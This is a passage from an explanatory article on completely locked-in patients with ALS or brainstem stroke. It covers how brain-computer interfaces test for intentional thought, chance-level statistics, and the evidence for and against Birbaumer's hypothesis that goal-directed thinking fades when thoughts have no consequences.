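# Complete locked-in syndrome and the claim that goal-directed thought is extinguished

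## Complete paralysis and how thought is inferred without movement

Locked-in syndrome (LIS) is near-total paralysis in a conscious person who can still communicate with a small movement, usually of the eyes. Someone who has lost that last movement too, but whom doctors presume to be conscious, is in the completely locked-in state (CLIS). A person in CLIS cannot press a switch or look at a letter, and nobody can tell from their behaviour whether they are following a conversation. Since the 1990s researchers have tried to take answers directly from the brain, but these attempts mostly failed with completely paralysed people. To explain the failures, the neuroscientist Niels Birbaumer and colleagues proposed that goal-directed thought (thinking that aims at an outcome, such as intending, planning or deciding to answer) fades in people whose thoughts no longer have any effect.

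LIS usually begins suddenly. The most common cause is a stroke in the brainstem, the stalk that joins the brain to the spinal cord, which accounts for about 60% of cases according to NEJM Journal Watch. The injury is typically at the front of the pons, the middle part of the brainstem, where the fibres that carry commands to the limbs, face and throat run close together. Blinking and up-and-down eye movement usually survive, as does most of the cerebrum, the large upper part of the brain. The condition is rare, but its exact prevalence is unknown. *Locked Out* (2017), an article on the ethics of communicating with locked-in people, roughly estimates one or two people per million. *Update on How to Approach a Patient with Locked-In Syndrome* reports a higher rate in Norway, where hospitals must refer every case to one national unit. In 2021, the country had 51 people with LIS in a population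 of 5.5 million, or about nine per million.

Amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS) gradually destroys the nerve cells that control muscles, which can lead to complete locked-in syndrome (CLIS). ALS is the most common cause of CLIS in research on whether the syndrome extinguishes goal-directed thought.

### How people with ALS reach CLIS

ALS usually kills within two or three years of the first symptoms, because the breathing muscles fail. A ventilator connected through a tracheostomy, a surgical opening in the windpipe, prevents that death but does not stop the disease. Gobert, Merida and colleagues (2025), in *Disorder of consciousness rather than complete Locked-In Syndrome*, put average survival with a tracheostomy at seven years. Those extra years give the disease time to progress to CLIS. Eye movement tends to last longest, so many ventilated people come to spell with a letter board or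 an eye tracker.

Hayashi, Mochizuki and colleagues (2016), in *Clinicopathological characteristics of patients with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis*, traced the order in which 11 Japanese patients lost movement until they could no longer communicate. On average, these patients went on a ventilator 17 months after onset, lost their last means of communication at about 70 months, and lived roughly four more years. Up-and-down gaze failed first (the reverse of the stroke pattern), then side-to-side gaze, and any remaining movement slowed until it stopped.

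The start of complete locked-in syndrome (CLIS) can seldom be dated to a particular day. Bublitz, Becker and colleagues (2026), in *Ethical challenges in treatment-goal transitions in invasively ventilated ALS*, describe a phase of "communicative ambiguity", in which the eyes still flicker or drift and relatives still read answers into them, but no one can tell a deliberate signal from a reflex or tiredness. The boundary also depends on the equipment. Tonin, Jaramillo-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020), in *Auditory Electrooculogram-based Communication System for ALS Patients*, worked with four people who could no longer use an eye tracker but who formed whole sentences once electrodes picked up their tiny remaining eye movements. "Complete" in CLIS therefore means only that nobody has found a movement the person controls, and one may still exist.

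Most people with ALS never become completely locked in, even on a ventilator. Hayashi, Mochizuki and colleagues (2013), in *Communication disorder in amyotrophic lateral sclerosis after ventilation*, reviewed the records of 29 ventilated patients whom one Tokyo hospital had followed until death. Seven had lost all communication, while eleven could still produce sentences, in one case after 28 years. All seven had needed a ventilator within two years of onset, a sign that their disease progressed quickly. In surveys that the paper cites, a smaller share of ventilated patients, 11 to 13%, had lost all communication.

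Ventilation is the bigger filter, and its use depends on where a person lives. Gobert and colleagues report that about 5% of patients in Europe and 30% in Japan have a tracheostomy. *‘An Unimaginable Challenge’*, a cross-cultural study of the decision to ventilate, gives 27 to 45% for Japan and 1 to 15% for the United States, and calls the practice rare in Britain. In Japan, public insurance pays for ventilation, patient organisations recommend it, and doctors find it difficult to stop once it has begun. Most American insurers do not cover it.

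As a rough estimate, if one in eight ventilated patients loses all communication, about 4 in 100 Japanese patients would reach CLIS, compared with fewer than 1 in 100 European patients. The 11 patients from the 2016 study came from 320 autopsies (3.4%), which suggests that the Japanese figure is roughly right. In a German survey that Bublitz and colleagues cite, 48% of advance directives named the loss of communication as a reason to stop life-prolonging treatment. Very few people are therefore available for study, and they are unusual in having fast disease, surviving for a long time and choosing to continue treatment. This is why so much of the evidence comes from studies of one or two patients.

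### What a brain-computer interface does

A brain-computer interface (BCI) records brain activity, classifies the signal, and turns the result into a choice, a letter or a command.

A simple example is the device that Séguin, Maby and colleagues (2024) built for severely paralysed people, described in *The challenge of controlling an auditory BCI*. A synthetic voice repeats "yes" on the person's right and "no" on the left, in a jumbled order, and the person answers by listening to one side and ignoring the other. Electrodes on the scalp record the brain's response to each word (step one). The response differs slightly between words the person attends to and words they ignore, and the software has learned that difference from a calibration run in which the experimenters told the person which side to listen to. The software then works out which answer is more probable (step two), and the computer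 gives it as the reply (step three). Other systems use the result to pick a letter or move a cursor.

To answer through a BCI of this kind, a person must understand the question, decide on an answer, and then perform a mental task on request for several seconds. The BCI cannot pick up a stray thought, which is why its results are relevant to goal-directed thought. Someone who was awake and vaguely aware but never formed an intention to reply would fail.

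Researchers most often infer thought from electroencephalography (EEG), which measures voltage at the scalp. It needs no surgery, but bone and skin blur and weaken the signal. Near-infrared spectroscopy also works from outside the head. It shines light through the skull and measures how much comes back, which changes with the oxygen in the blood. Active brain tissue draws in oxygen-rich blood, but this response takes several seconds, so the method is slow.

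The alternative to recording from the scalp is to implant electrodes inside the skull. They can rest on the brain's surface or its outer covering (electrocorticography), or go into the tissue, where they can detect the firing of individual nerve cells. According to *Epidural electrocorticography for monitoring of arousal in locked-in state* (Martens, Bensch and colleagues, 2014), surface electrodes have a spatial resolution of millimetres rather than centimetres, and record peak signals of 50 to 100 microvolts rather than 10 to 20. Implanting them requires an operation and risks infection in someone already very ill.

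Implants can work well in ALS. *Current status and future prospects of brain–computer interfaces* describes one person who held conversations through implanted electrodes over more than eight months at home, and another who used an implant at home for around seven years. Gobert and colleagues point out that neither case shows an implant working in CLIS, because the first person could still communicate without the device and the second lost control of the implant at about the same time as their last reliable movements.

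### Chance level

Someone who answers yes/no questions by tossing a coin will get half of them right on average, and will often do better than that. Chance level is the accuracy that guessing could plausibly reach, given the number of trials. For *n* questions, the probability of getting *k* or more right by guessing is

$$P(X \ge k) = \sum_{i=k}^{n} \binom{n}{i} \left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{n}$$

A score of 70% on 10 yes-or-no questions is almost no evidence that the answers are more than luck. Of the 1,024 equally likely patterns of right and wrong answers, 176 contain seven or more right, so random guessing would do this well about 17% of the time. The same score on 100 questions is very hard to explain by luck, because random guessing would get 70 or more right only about once in 25,000 attempts.

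Researchers usually accept a result if guessing would produce it less than 5% of the time. By that standard, a person must answer 9 out of 10 questions correctly, but only 59 out of 100. Gobert and colleagues set chance level at 83% for 12 questions, 70% for 20 and 62.5% for 40. For 200 questions, any score above 56% is enough, according to *Machine learning and EEG can classify passive viewing of discrete categories*.

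By the same arithmetic, a patient who is really answering can fail the test. A patient who can steer the device with only 70% reliability would get the required nine out of 10 questions right only about 15% of the time. With 100 questions, they would almost always pass, but very ill people tire quickly and may manage only a short session. Repeating short sessions helps only if the researchers count all of them, because random answers will eventually pass too. Over 20 separate tests at the 5% standard, random answers are more likely than not to pass at least once.

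Above-chance accuracy is also far from enough for communication. *Detection of motor execution using a hybrid fNIRS-biosignal BCI* uses 70% as the minimum accuracy for proper control of a device. At that level, three in ten answers to a question like "Are you in pain?" would still be wrong.

### Why a failed test is hard to interpret

If a patient scores well above chance on new questions with known answers, that is good evidence that they are listening, understanding and choosing their answers. A score at chance is much harder to interpret. The patient may have no goal-directed thought left, either because thought faded once it no longer had any effect or because ALS spread to the parts of the brain needed for thinking (about 15% of people with ALS eventually meet the criteria for frontotemporal dementia, according to Bublitz and colleagues). But a patient with a clear mind can also score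 at chance, for several reasons.

People with complete locked-in syndrome (CLIS) may not hear the questions they are asked. *Amyotrophic lateral sclerosis in totally locked-in state* (2013) reports autopsies of seven people who had lost all communication. All seven had severe degeneration in the core of the brainstem, and the damage included the pathways for hearing and touch. Nagao, in *Clinical feature of ALS with communication disturbance*, tested the brain responses of six living patients in this state and found one who responded to visual stimulation but not to sound or touch. This patient also had the worst brain atrophy of the six, so more than one explanation may apply to the same person. Hayashi and colleagues likewise found the visual pathways well preserved in their 11 autopsies. The pathway from the eye to the brain may outlast the one from the ear, but tests in CLIS mostly rely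 on hearing because a person who cannot aim their eyes cannot search a screen.

People with complete locked-in syndrome may be asleep when they are questioned. Sleep is hard for an observer to detect in someone who cannot open, close or move their eyes at will. Martens and colleagues recorded brain activity around the clock for 30 days from a 40-year-old man with ALS, using electrodes over his brain's outer covering. Slow waves typical of sleep or very low arousal often began around midnight, but they also appeared during the day and were sometimes absent for more than 24 hours. *Locked Out* notes that such episodes can last only a few tens of seconds, so one could disrupt a question without anyone noticing.

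This man had been unable to control his eyes for more than a month when his doctors started him on amantadine, a drug that can raise alertness. Eleven days later he answered questions reliably with his eyes for about 30 minutes. He confirmed that he wanted to live and that he did not regret the operation. He never responded again. Because this is a single case with no comparison, it is unclear whether the drug caused the response. Still, anyone who had tested him the week before he answered could easily have concluded that he was no longer conscious.

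Finally, a person may fail because the device is poor or the task is too demanding. When Séguin and colleagues tried their yes/no system on 18 healthy people, 17 scored above chance. Of the four people with ALS who tried it, two controlled it perfectly and two scored at chance. All three people with LIS from brainstem injury who tried it failed. LIS by definition leaves a person conscious, so the test can miss conscious people. Perhaps following one of two overlapping voices takes a kind of sustained attention that brainstem damage disrupts, or the signals were too weak for the software.

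An experimenter can clear up such doubts by asking the person, if they can still blink. Hayashi and colleagues (2013) point out that once the last movement has gone, there is no independent way to ask whether the device has given the person's answer correctly. They recommend introducing communication aids early for that reason. An apparent success in CLIS therefore has to rest on the statistics alone, or on messages so specific that chance could hardly have produced them.

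When a completely paralysed person's answers are no better than chance, it is unclear whether goal-directed thought has gone. If it has, the paralysis may have extinguished it, or the disease may have destroyed the brain that produced it.

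## The hypothesis that thought fades when it has no consequences

Birbaumer and colleagues took their explanation of the BCI failures from research on learning. In that research, extinction is the decline of a learned response that no longer has its usual consequence. A rat that has learned to press a lever for food presses less and less after the food stops coming. According to the extinction hypothesis, goal-directed thought declines in the same way during long complete paralysis. Suppose a locked-in woman looks up to tell a nurse that she is cold, and the nurse fetches a blanket. Once her eyes stop moving, she can want the blanket as much as before, but wanting it has no effect.

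### How the idea arose

Birbaumer came to BCIs from neurofeedback, which gives people an immediate signal of their brain activity so that they can learn to change it. Neurofeedback is a kind of operant learning, which means learning to produce a response because of its past consequences. In 1969, the physiologist Eberhard Fetz showed that the response can be the firing of brain cells. He taught a monkey to raise or lower the firing of cells in its cortex, the brain's outer layer, by rewarding it with juice or food.

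Birbaumer's group tried the same principle on people whose epilepsy did not respond to drugs. The patients saw slow shifts in their brain's voltage as a rocket on a screen, and practised moving the voltage in the direction that makes a seizure less likely. In *Your Thoughts are (were) Free!*, Birbaumer (2024) recalls that the training took more than 50 hours, that 35% of the patients stopped having seizures and that almost all had fewer. The group reasoned that people who could control a brain signal this well could also use it to choose letters on a computer.

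Some severely paralysed people learned to spell this way, but people in CLIS did not. In *Breaking the silence* (2006), Birbaumer, whose method rewarded people for changing their brain activity, raised the idea that years without any such reward might extinguish goal-directed thought. A fault in the electrodes or software was another possible explanation. Two years later, Andrea Kübler and Birbaumer pooled results from patients at different stages of paralysis and found that people could learn to use a BCI at every stage except CLIS. The title of their paper ends with the question "extinction of goal directed thinking in completely paralysed patients?"

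By 2012, Birbaumer, Piccione and colleagues had moved from asking to arguing that learned responses and intentional cognitive processes both extinguish in people with ALS after long complete paralysis, though they also described their paper, *Ideomotor silence*, as "some speculations". Liberati and Birbaumer (2012), in *Using brain-computer interfaces to overcome the extinction of goal-directed thinking*, extended the idea to people in a minimally conscious state, whose awareness is reduced and comes and goes. By 2013 no BCI, implanted or not, had given anyone in CLIS lasting communication, and the group took this as a sign that the problem lay in learning and attention.

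A year later, Birbaumer and Hummel made a slightly weaker claim in *Habit learning and brain-machine interfaces (BMI)*. They argued that in completely paralysed people the "thought pump" may extinguish "at least partially". They borrowed the term from the neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg, who used it for a mechanism in the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain.

### Ideas made from the effects of movement

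The hypothesis rests on ideomotor theory, which holds that our ideas of action come from effects we have experienced and that we act by anticipating those effects. For example, a baby waves an arm and happens to hit a rattle. After this has happened many times, the baby can start the movement by thinking of the sound. Silvoni, Occhigrossi and colleagues (2024), in *Brain Function, Learning, and Role of Feedback in Complete Paralysis*, trace the theory to Aristotle and, in modern psychology, to William James and Carl Lange in the late nineteenth century.

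They describe the learning as a chain in which a stimulus prompts a response and the response produces an effect. The person compares this effect with the one they expected, and any difference changes how they plan the response next time. For the locked-in woman, the nurse's question is the stimulus, looking up is the response, and the blanket is the effect. If the nurse brings a glass of water instead, the woman learns to signal more clearly.

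In CLIS, the woman may still hear the question (the stimulus) perfectly well and even plan to look up. But no muscle carries out the plan, so she has no effect to compare with the one she expected. Silvoni and colleagues write that, according to the hypothesis, this loss would affect the production of ideas and the ability to think ahead, and after a long time would extinguish response planning and goal-directed ideas.

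She has lost the link between her thoughts and events. Pleasant things still happen to her, but a nurse may bring her a blanket at ten every evening whether or not she wants it. Learning theorists call this link a contingency, and operant learning depends on it.

Some versions of ideomotor theory cover all thinking, not just ideas of action. Margaret Washburn, an American psychologist who published a motor theory of thought in 1916, held that all thinking originates in movements, some of them too small to see. Birbaumer's 2024 article opens with her sentence "Whatever interferes with tentative movements will inhibit all thinking." Birbaumer then asks readers to imagine someone completely paralysed from birth, whom others carry in and out of a house on a stretcher. He argues that this person would never form the idea of a house, because seeing it without ever walking in or out would not be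 enough.

Even if that is right, it does not show that people with ALS would lose the idea, since they walked in and out of houses for decades before they fell ill. Ideomotor theory is about how people acquire ideas, and the extinction hypothesis depends on the further premise that ideas fade unless they keep having effects. That premise comes from experiments on operant learning, in which animals stop responding when the reward stops.

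One of Birbaumer's own examples fits poorly with the premise. He points out that people born without a limb do not get phantom pain, while amputees can, and he infers that the idea of a limb comes from having used it. But he also says that amputees can imagine the missing limb at any time, because past movements have stored it in memory. The idea of the limb therefore lasts even though the limb has had no effect on anything since the amputation.

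### The paralysed rats

The 2012 paper also drew on experiments with rats under curare, a drug that paralyses by stopping nerve signals from reaching muscle. In the 1960s most psychologists believed that operant learning worked only for movements of the skeletal muscles, not for the heart or gut. The American psychologist Neal Miller wanted to show otherwise. Because a rat that can move might change its heart rate by tensing its muscles, Miller and his colleagues paralysed the rats and kept them alive on a ventilator. They rewarded them, sometimes with pleasant electrical stimulation of the brain, when the animals' heart rate moved in the chosen direction. *Learning of visceral and glandular responses* (1969) reported that the rats had learned to change their heart rate.

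Later attempts produced smaller and smaller effects. After Miller had spent years trying to recover his famous result, he and Barry Dworkin reported in 1986 that they could not, in *Failure to replicate visceral learning in the acute curarized rat preparation*.

Birbaumer and colleagues saw a parallel with their patients, since paralysed rats and paralysed people had both failed at operant learning. The parallel deserves only limited weight.

 

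The experimenters rewarded the rats immediately whenever their heart rate changed as intended, so the rats were in the position of a patient with a working BCI rather than one whose thoughts have no effect. The paralysis in an acute experiment also lasts hours, while people spend years in CLIS. The rats didn't lose anything they had learned before, since the experiment was about acquiring a new response. A simpler explanation for the failure is that rats cannot learn to control their heart rate directly, paralysed or not. If Miller's first results had held up, they would have been good evidence that a paralysed animal can learn from consequences. Without them, that evidence is gone, but this doesn't show that a paralysed animal cannot learn from consequences.

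### Extinction in numbers

A standard rule from learning theory shows how extinction would proceed:

$$V \leftarrow V + \alpha\,(r - V)$$

Here *V* is the strength of a response, or roughly how much the learner expects to gain from it. *r* is the consequence that follows, with 1 for the full usual reward and 0 for nothing. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far each attempt moves *V* towards *r*.

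If nothing ever follows, *r* = 0 and each attempt multiplies *V* by (1 − α). After *n* attempts,

$$V_n = (1-\alpha)^n\,V_0$$

With α = 0.05, the response loses half its strength in 14 attempts. After 100 attempts, about 0.6% of its starting strength remains (0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.006).

Under this rule, time matters only because attempts add up. Someone who tries to answer 20 times a day would make 100 attempts in five days. For the same decline to take a year at that rate, α would have to be about 0.0007. The hypothesis doesn't specify α, so it doesn't predict how long the decline would take, and Silvoni and colleagues acknowledge that its first version never defined how long the paralysis must last.

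The result also depends heavily on *r* being exactly zero. If a thought still brings the person something worth 0.3 on this scale, *V* falls and levels off at 0.3, so a weakened habit of thinking would persist indefinitely.

### Whether a thought behaves like a lever press

Extinguished responses often come back. A rat that has stopped pressing a lever may start again after a day's rest, even with no food in between (spontaneous recovery). A few free pellets can also restart the pressing (reinstatement). Much of the original learning evidently survives extinction, which the simple rule above does not capture because it overwrites the old value of *V*.

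If goal-directed thought extinguishes like lever pressing, it should be fairly easy to revive. A person in CLIS might try again after a rest, or once a device starts to respond. So extinction doesn't explain well why a patient would fail with a BCI over months of training, unless the device never gave them a usable reward.

Birbaumer's own favourite animal model supports the same conclusion. The psychologist Edward Taub cut the nerves that carry sensation from one arm of a monkey but left the nerves that move the arm intact. The monkey stopped using the arm, as if it were paralysed. Taub then tied up the good arm for several weeks, and after many failed attempts the monkey began to bring food to its mouth with the other. Taub called the original loss learned non-use, and therapists now restrain the healthy arm of stroke patients on the same principle.

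The monkey stopped using one arm after failing with it, but it still wanted food and worked out how to get it with the other. A person in CLIS has no other movement to switch to, so the comparison may understate what happens to them. But it does not show that they would also stop wanting and planning.

Reviving a response may also be harder in CLIS than in Taub's laboratory, because a BCI can reward an attempt only if the person makes one, and someone who has given up never finds out that the device works. Neurofeedback partly avoids this problem. Brain signals rise and fall on their own, so the device can reward a signal that happens to change in the right direction, much as Fetz did with the monkey.

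A more basic difficulty is that thoughts have consequences inside the head. Someone who works out a sum, recalls an old teacher's name or finds the right ending for a story gets a result without moving a muscle. Birbaumer himself writes that thinking serves to put off an immediate response in favour of "purely" internal problem-solving, which draws on connections already learned. On that account, a solved problem is itself a consequence, so *r* is above zero.

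Silvoni and colleagues also cite the psychologist Albert Bandura, who argued that people act largely on the consequences they anticipate, and that immediate outside rewards do not control most of what they do. A defender of the hypothesis could reply that anticipation also fades if the expected consequences never come. Someone who has planned every day for three years what to tell their daughter, and has never told her, may well stop planning it. This reply is plausible for thoughts aimed at other people, but much less convincing for mental arithmetic or daydreaming.

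Silvoni and colleagues write that the extinction may be either the cause or the consequence of reduced synaptic plasticity, the capacity of connections between nerve cells to change with experience. If ALS damages that capacity directly, a patient could lose the ability to learn even if their thoughts had never stopped having effects. In that case, restoring the effects of thought would do little good, though it should help a patient whose thinking faded only because it had no effects.

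### Three claims under one name

Birbaumer and colleagues sometimes write of the extinction of goal-directed thinking and sometimes of the extinction of thinking or thought, which is a much stronger claim.

BCI failures bear directly on the most modest claim, that people in CLIS cannot gain operant control of their brain signals. But this is an unusual skill, since nobody can feel their own neurons firing, and a person who lacks it could still have a full mental life. Birbaumer compares it to balancing on a bicycle, which people can do without being able to say how, and notes that non-invasive training usually gives only partial control.

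A bolder claim is that people in CLIS no longer have goal-directed thoughts. *Locked Out* quotes an earlier formulation, a "cessation of voluntary cognitive activity, goal directed thinking and imagery", and explains it as the loss of the will, meaning the ability to form intentions. A failed BCI trial is only weak evidence for this claim. The claim also matters more for patient care, because patients who form no intentions may have no present wishes about their treatment to discover, whereas those who only lack control of a brain signal may still have firm ones.

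The broadest version of the hypothesis is that all thought stops, including memories, images and the understanding of speech. The phrase "extinction of thinking" suggests this, but the argument from lost consequences does not support it, since a tune can run through someone's head without serving any goal. In 2024, Birbaumer assumed only a partial loss of thinking and imagination over several years without communication, and held that successful communication keeps thinking going.

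### Why classical conditioning might survive

Classical conditioning is learning that one stimulus signals another, with no need for a voluntary response. Ivan Pavlov's dogs, for example, salivated at a sound that had regularly come before food. Paralysis breaks the link between a person's responses and their effects, but an experimenter can still follow a sound with a touch every time. Birbaumer and colleagues therefore expected this kind of learning to outlast operant learning, and in 2012 they suggested, from preliminary data, that it was the only route to communication left in long-term complete paralysis.

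They planned to condition the brain's response to meaning. The experimenter plays many statements whose truth the patient knows, such as "Berlin is the capital of Germany" and "Berlin is the capital of France". One stimulus follows the true statements and a different one follows the false statements. If the patient's brain comes to anticipate the right stimulus, true and false statements will produce different brain responses. The experimenter can then play a statement such as "Your back hurts" and see whether the brain's response is more like its response to true statements or to false ones.

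Conditioning to meaning is attractive because the patient does not have to decide to reply. *Semantic Classical Conditioning and Brain-Computer Interface Control* explains that BCIs that use the brain's response to a chosen item need little training but require sustained, focused attention. Birbaumer and Hummel argued that conditioning to meaning may allow communication even in completely paralysed people whose responses have no effects.

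This expectation shows how much thought the authors believed might remain. To respond differently to the two statements about Berlin, a patient must understand them and, in some sense, recognise which is true, which someone who had lost all thought could not do. If conditioning to meaning worked in a patient who failed every operant task, that would be evidence against the claim that all thought stops, but it would not show whether the patient still had goals.

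It would also be an uncertain way to learn what a patient wants. Unlike "Your back hurts," which depends on a sensation, "You want to go on living" is true only if the patient has that wish, and under the hypothesis they might no longer form one.

### What would refute the hypothesis

Silvoni and colleagues state that a single patient could disprove the hypothesis. That patient would have to enter CLIS with no history of controlling a BCI that depends on operant learning, and then learn to communicate through it.

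The order matters because supporters of the hypothesis had suggested that learning to use a BCI while a person can still move their eyes could prevent extinction. The person's thoughts may then go on having effects after the last movement fails, and they may carry the skill into CLIS. Success in such a person, or in someone who is not completely paralysed, would therefore fit the hypothesis. Silvoni and colleagues cite a man with ALS who used an implant to produce very accurate speech in 2024. He could still move his eyes and neck when he joined the study, so his case is not evidence against the hypothesis.

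The condition is unusually clear for a theory about the mind, and meeting it would count against stronger claims as well as the most modest one. A patient who learns to control a brain signal and uses it to spell out a request plainly has goals and thinks.

The condition is incomplete because it sets no minimum time in CLIS. If a patient succeeds after four months, a defender can reply that extinction takes four years. That reply would save a weaker hypothesis about very long isolation, but it would give up the claim that complete paralysis by itself prevents a person from learning. The weaker hypothesis would also need a stated time limit before anyone could test it.

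## Early interface trials in completely paralysed patients

The extinction hypothesis was based on a pattern across many BCI trials. In *Brain–computer interfaces and communication in paralysis*, Kübler and Birbaumer (2008) pooled results from 35 people who had trained with a BCI, 29 with ALS and six with other severe neurological diseases. Seven were in CLIS, and none of them gained even yes-or-no communication.

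Most of the 35 had learned to control slow cortical potentials, the gradual voltage shifts that Birbaumer's group had earlier taught people with epilepsy to regulate. Iversen, Ghanayim and colleagues (2008), in *Conditional associative learning examined in a paralyzed patient with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis*, used the same signal with a 44-year-old man who could still move his eyes and, slightly, one foot. In each five-second trial, a computer took a baseline reading of his brain's voltage, then moved a cursor across a laptop screen. The cursor rose if the voltage became more negative than the baseline and fell if it became more positive. When he steered it into the correct one of two boxes, a smiley face appeared.

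The man learned from the smileys alone that a dollar sign went with blue, an ampersand with red and a hash sign with green, and then that each colour went with a shape. The first set took him 11 sessions of 70 trials, the second only two. He could then match the signs to the shapes at least 90% of the time, though nobody had taught him those pairs. The smiley also appeared during these tests, so he may have learned a little from them. Someone with almost no movement left can evidently still learn from the consequences of a brain signal.

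### Why the results pointed to a break at CLIS

Among all 35 people, worse paralysis correlated strongly with worse control of the BCI. The correlation disappeared when Kübler and Birbaumer excluded the seven people in CLIS, and it did not return when they added patients from other research groups. This suggests that control does not decline gradually as paralysis spreads.

A few extreme cases can easily produce such a correlation. Suppose 28 people who can still move average 75%, regardless of how disabled they are, and seven completely paralysed people average 50%. A line fitted to all 35 scores slopes downwards, even though paralysis makes no difference to scores until it is complete.

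Extinction would explain a break at exactly this point, because a person's intentions go on having effects until the last movement fails.

The 2008 analysis found no link between disability and BCI control short of CLIS, and this result has held up well. With 28 people, the analysis could have missed a mild decline, because a correlation would have to reach about 0.37 to be statistically significant. But Silvoni (2017), in *Performance of brain-computer communication in Amyotrophic Lateral Sclerosis*, lists five later or overlapping studies that also found no link. One of them, McCane (2014), tested 25 people with ALS on a visual speller where guessing would score 3%. Seventeen averaged 92%, and most of those 17 were severely disabled. The other eight averaged 12%, and all eight had eyesight problems, such as double vision or drooping lids.

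The evidence for a drop in BCI control at CLIS comes from just seven people, and several other things, including eyesight, also change when patients lose their last movement. If poor vision ruins BCI control in people who can still communicate, it should do so even more often in CLIS.

Researchers also have to choose patients differently in CLIS, because they can no longer check whether a patient agrees to take part, understands the task or finds it too fast. Some of the seven may have had severe brain degeneration that would have excluded them from the study if anyone could have detected it. Silvoni reports that Kübler and Birbaumer themselves considered cognitive decline, differences in motivation and training, and the possibility that poor ventilation had deprived some patients' brains of oxygen.

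Tests that require no answer suggest people in CLIS differ a great deal. Silvoni describes a 2003 study by Boris Kotchoubey and colleagues, who recorded brain responses to sounds and language in three people in CLIS. The first person's responses indicated adequate language comprehension, the second's were mostly intact with some abnormalities, and the third showed no activity related to the tasks. Birbaumer's group concluded that people in CLIS can take in information passively but no longer form intentions. This could be true of the first two patients, but the third probably had a more general problem. A BCI trial would have recorded the same failure for all three.

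The hypothesis that thought fades for lack of consequences also predicts that people who entered CLIS a month ago should do better than people who entered it five years ago. The seven cases could not test this because everyone failed.

### A man followed into CLIS

Researchers can separate some of these explanations by following one person through the change. In *Transition from the locked in to the completely locked-in state* (2011), Ramos Murguialday, Hill and colleagues followed a man with ALS for nine months. He had a grid of 112 electrodes inside his skull. He is the same man whose sleep and arousal Martens and colleagues monitored, and who briefly answered questions with his eyes after taking amantadine.

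The team recorded from his facial muscles, his eyes and his external anal sphincter, which many researchers had assumed to be the last muscle to remain under voluntary control. In this man the eyes failed last. He could still move them, slowly and for short periods, when the sphincter already showed no activity.

Once he was in CLIS, his brain still responded to sounds and to someone else moving his limbs, but not to vibration anywhere the team tested on his body. He had also lost useful sight. Silvoni reports that his corneas were too dry to survive because he could not blink and apparently did not get adequate nursing. He would have failed a test that used a screen or a vibrating pad, however clearly he was thinking. Ramos Murguialday and colleagues concluded that sound and the sense of limb position were the only routes left for a BCI.

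*Assessing attention and cognitive function in completely locked-in state* (Bensch, Martens and colleagues, 2014) reports four tests of one patient's attention and understanding, two before his last communication and two after it. In all four, his brain reacted automatically to an odd sound in a series of identical ones. A second reaction, which depends on paying attention, was normal in the first three tests and missing in the fourth, some weeks into the completely locked-in state. His responses to the meaning of words were inconsistent.

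The patient may have been half asleep during the fourth test, although a defender of the hypothesis could take the missing reaction as the start of extinction. The slow brain waves typical of drowsiness had increased when his responses became abnormal, and Soekadar, Born and colleagues found in *Fragmentation of Slow Wave Sleep after Onset of Complete Locked-In State* that his deep sleep had become fragmented after he entered CLIS.

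His answers after taking amantadine are better evidence about whether he still had goals, because he gave them after more than a month without control of his eyes. If extinction took only days, as it would under the simple learning rule with α = 0.05 and 20 attempts a day, he would have stopped trying to answer by then. This one episode is therefore evidence against fast extinction, but it doesn't show what years of CLIS would do.

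### Conscious patients who fail

A BCI can also fail in people who can certainly think. The yes/no system that Séguin and colleagues tested in Lyon worked for nearly all the healthy volunteers but failed for five of the seven patients, including all three with LIS from brainstem injury. All seven patients could communicate by other means at the time.

The task was difficult. Each stream of "yes" or "no" contained 30 short words lasting 100 milliseconds and six longer ones lasting 150. The person had to count the longer words on one side while ignoring the other. Each answer took 18 seconds for healthy people and up to 36 for patients. The healthy volunteers answered 50 simple questions with an average accuracy of 86%. The experimenters told the patients which side to listen to instead of asking them questions, but each patient had only one session.

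Some of the failures had obvious physical causes. One man with LIS had a facial spasm that obscured the signal from every electrode. Another had been deaf in one ear since before his injury, so he heard both words on the same side. The software never learned to tell attended words from ignored ones for either man, and the team did not go on to a proper test. The third person with LIS reached 70% in a second calibration and then fell back to chance.

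All seven patients could hear at least some of the longer words, but in five of them the recordings showed no reliable difference between the brain's responses to long and short words. A researcher who had only the recordings, as is the case with patients in CLIS, could have concluded that these five people did not notice the difference in length.

The results also depended on the choice of analysis. One patient with ALS scored at chance during the session, but reached 87% when Séguin and colleagues reanalysed the same data with fewer electrodes. The score fell to 63% when they also removed signals caused by eye movements and other interference, so part of the apparent success may have come from the eyes. They cite a similar case of a patient in CLIS who scored at chance in a 2022 study of combined sounds and images. A later analysis found some differences between that patient's responses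 to the items they were supposed to choose and their responses to the others, which suggests they may have been trying.

The Lyon figures allow a rough estimate of how much a failed test should change anyone's mind. Suppose that before the test a doctor thinks it equally likely that a patient can or cannot still form the intention to answer. A patient who cannot will fail about 95% of the time, given the usual 5% standard. If *f* is the failure rate among patients who can, then after a failure

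$$P(\text{intention absent} \mid \text{fail}) = \frac{0.95}{0.95 + f}$$

If we assume the healthy volunteers' failure rate (1 in 18), a failed test raises the probability that the intention is absent from 50% to 94%. If we assume the seven patients' failure rate (5 in 7), the probability rises only to 57%. Someone who has tried the device only on healthy people would therefore give a failed test much more weight than someone who has tried it on patients.

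Seven failures out of seven, as in the 2008 analysis, are stronger evidence than one. If all seven people had clear minds and each had an independent 5-in-7 chance of failing, they would all fail only about 9% of the time. But people in CLIS often share problems, such as damaged eyes and broken sleep, that make failure more likely for all of them. If 90% of clear-minded people in CLIS failed, all seven would fail almost half the time. Nobody knows the real rate. The Lyon sample, which gives the 5-in-7 figure, is tiny, and its patients had less practice than many in the older studies, so the figure may be too high for people with months of training.

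Séguin and colleagues also noticed that three of the five patients who failed showed no normal eye movements in their recordings, while both patients who succeeded did. The brain systems that plan eye movements overlap with those that direct attention, including attention to sound. Losing eye movement might therefore make it harder to concentrate on one voice, without affecting whether the person has anything to say. Performance would then drop when the eyes stop moving, as it would if goal-directed thought were extinguished.

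The two successful patients also provide a little evidence about feedback. After their tenth trial, a fault disconnected the announced answers from their brain signals, so the computer was in effect announcing answers at random. Both patients continued for another 20 trials, about ten minutes, and the recordings show that they directed their attention correctly every time. Evidently they did not need a reward for each attempt to keep following an instruction, though ten minutes is far too short to test a hypothesis about years of paralysis.

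### A woman who kept control into CLIS

In 2008 Kübler and Birbaumer called it "an open empirical question" whether people could learn to control a brain-computer interface while locked in and keep that ability after entering complete locked-in syndrome. If they could, early training might protect them from the extinction of goal-directed thought.

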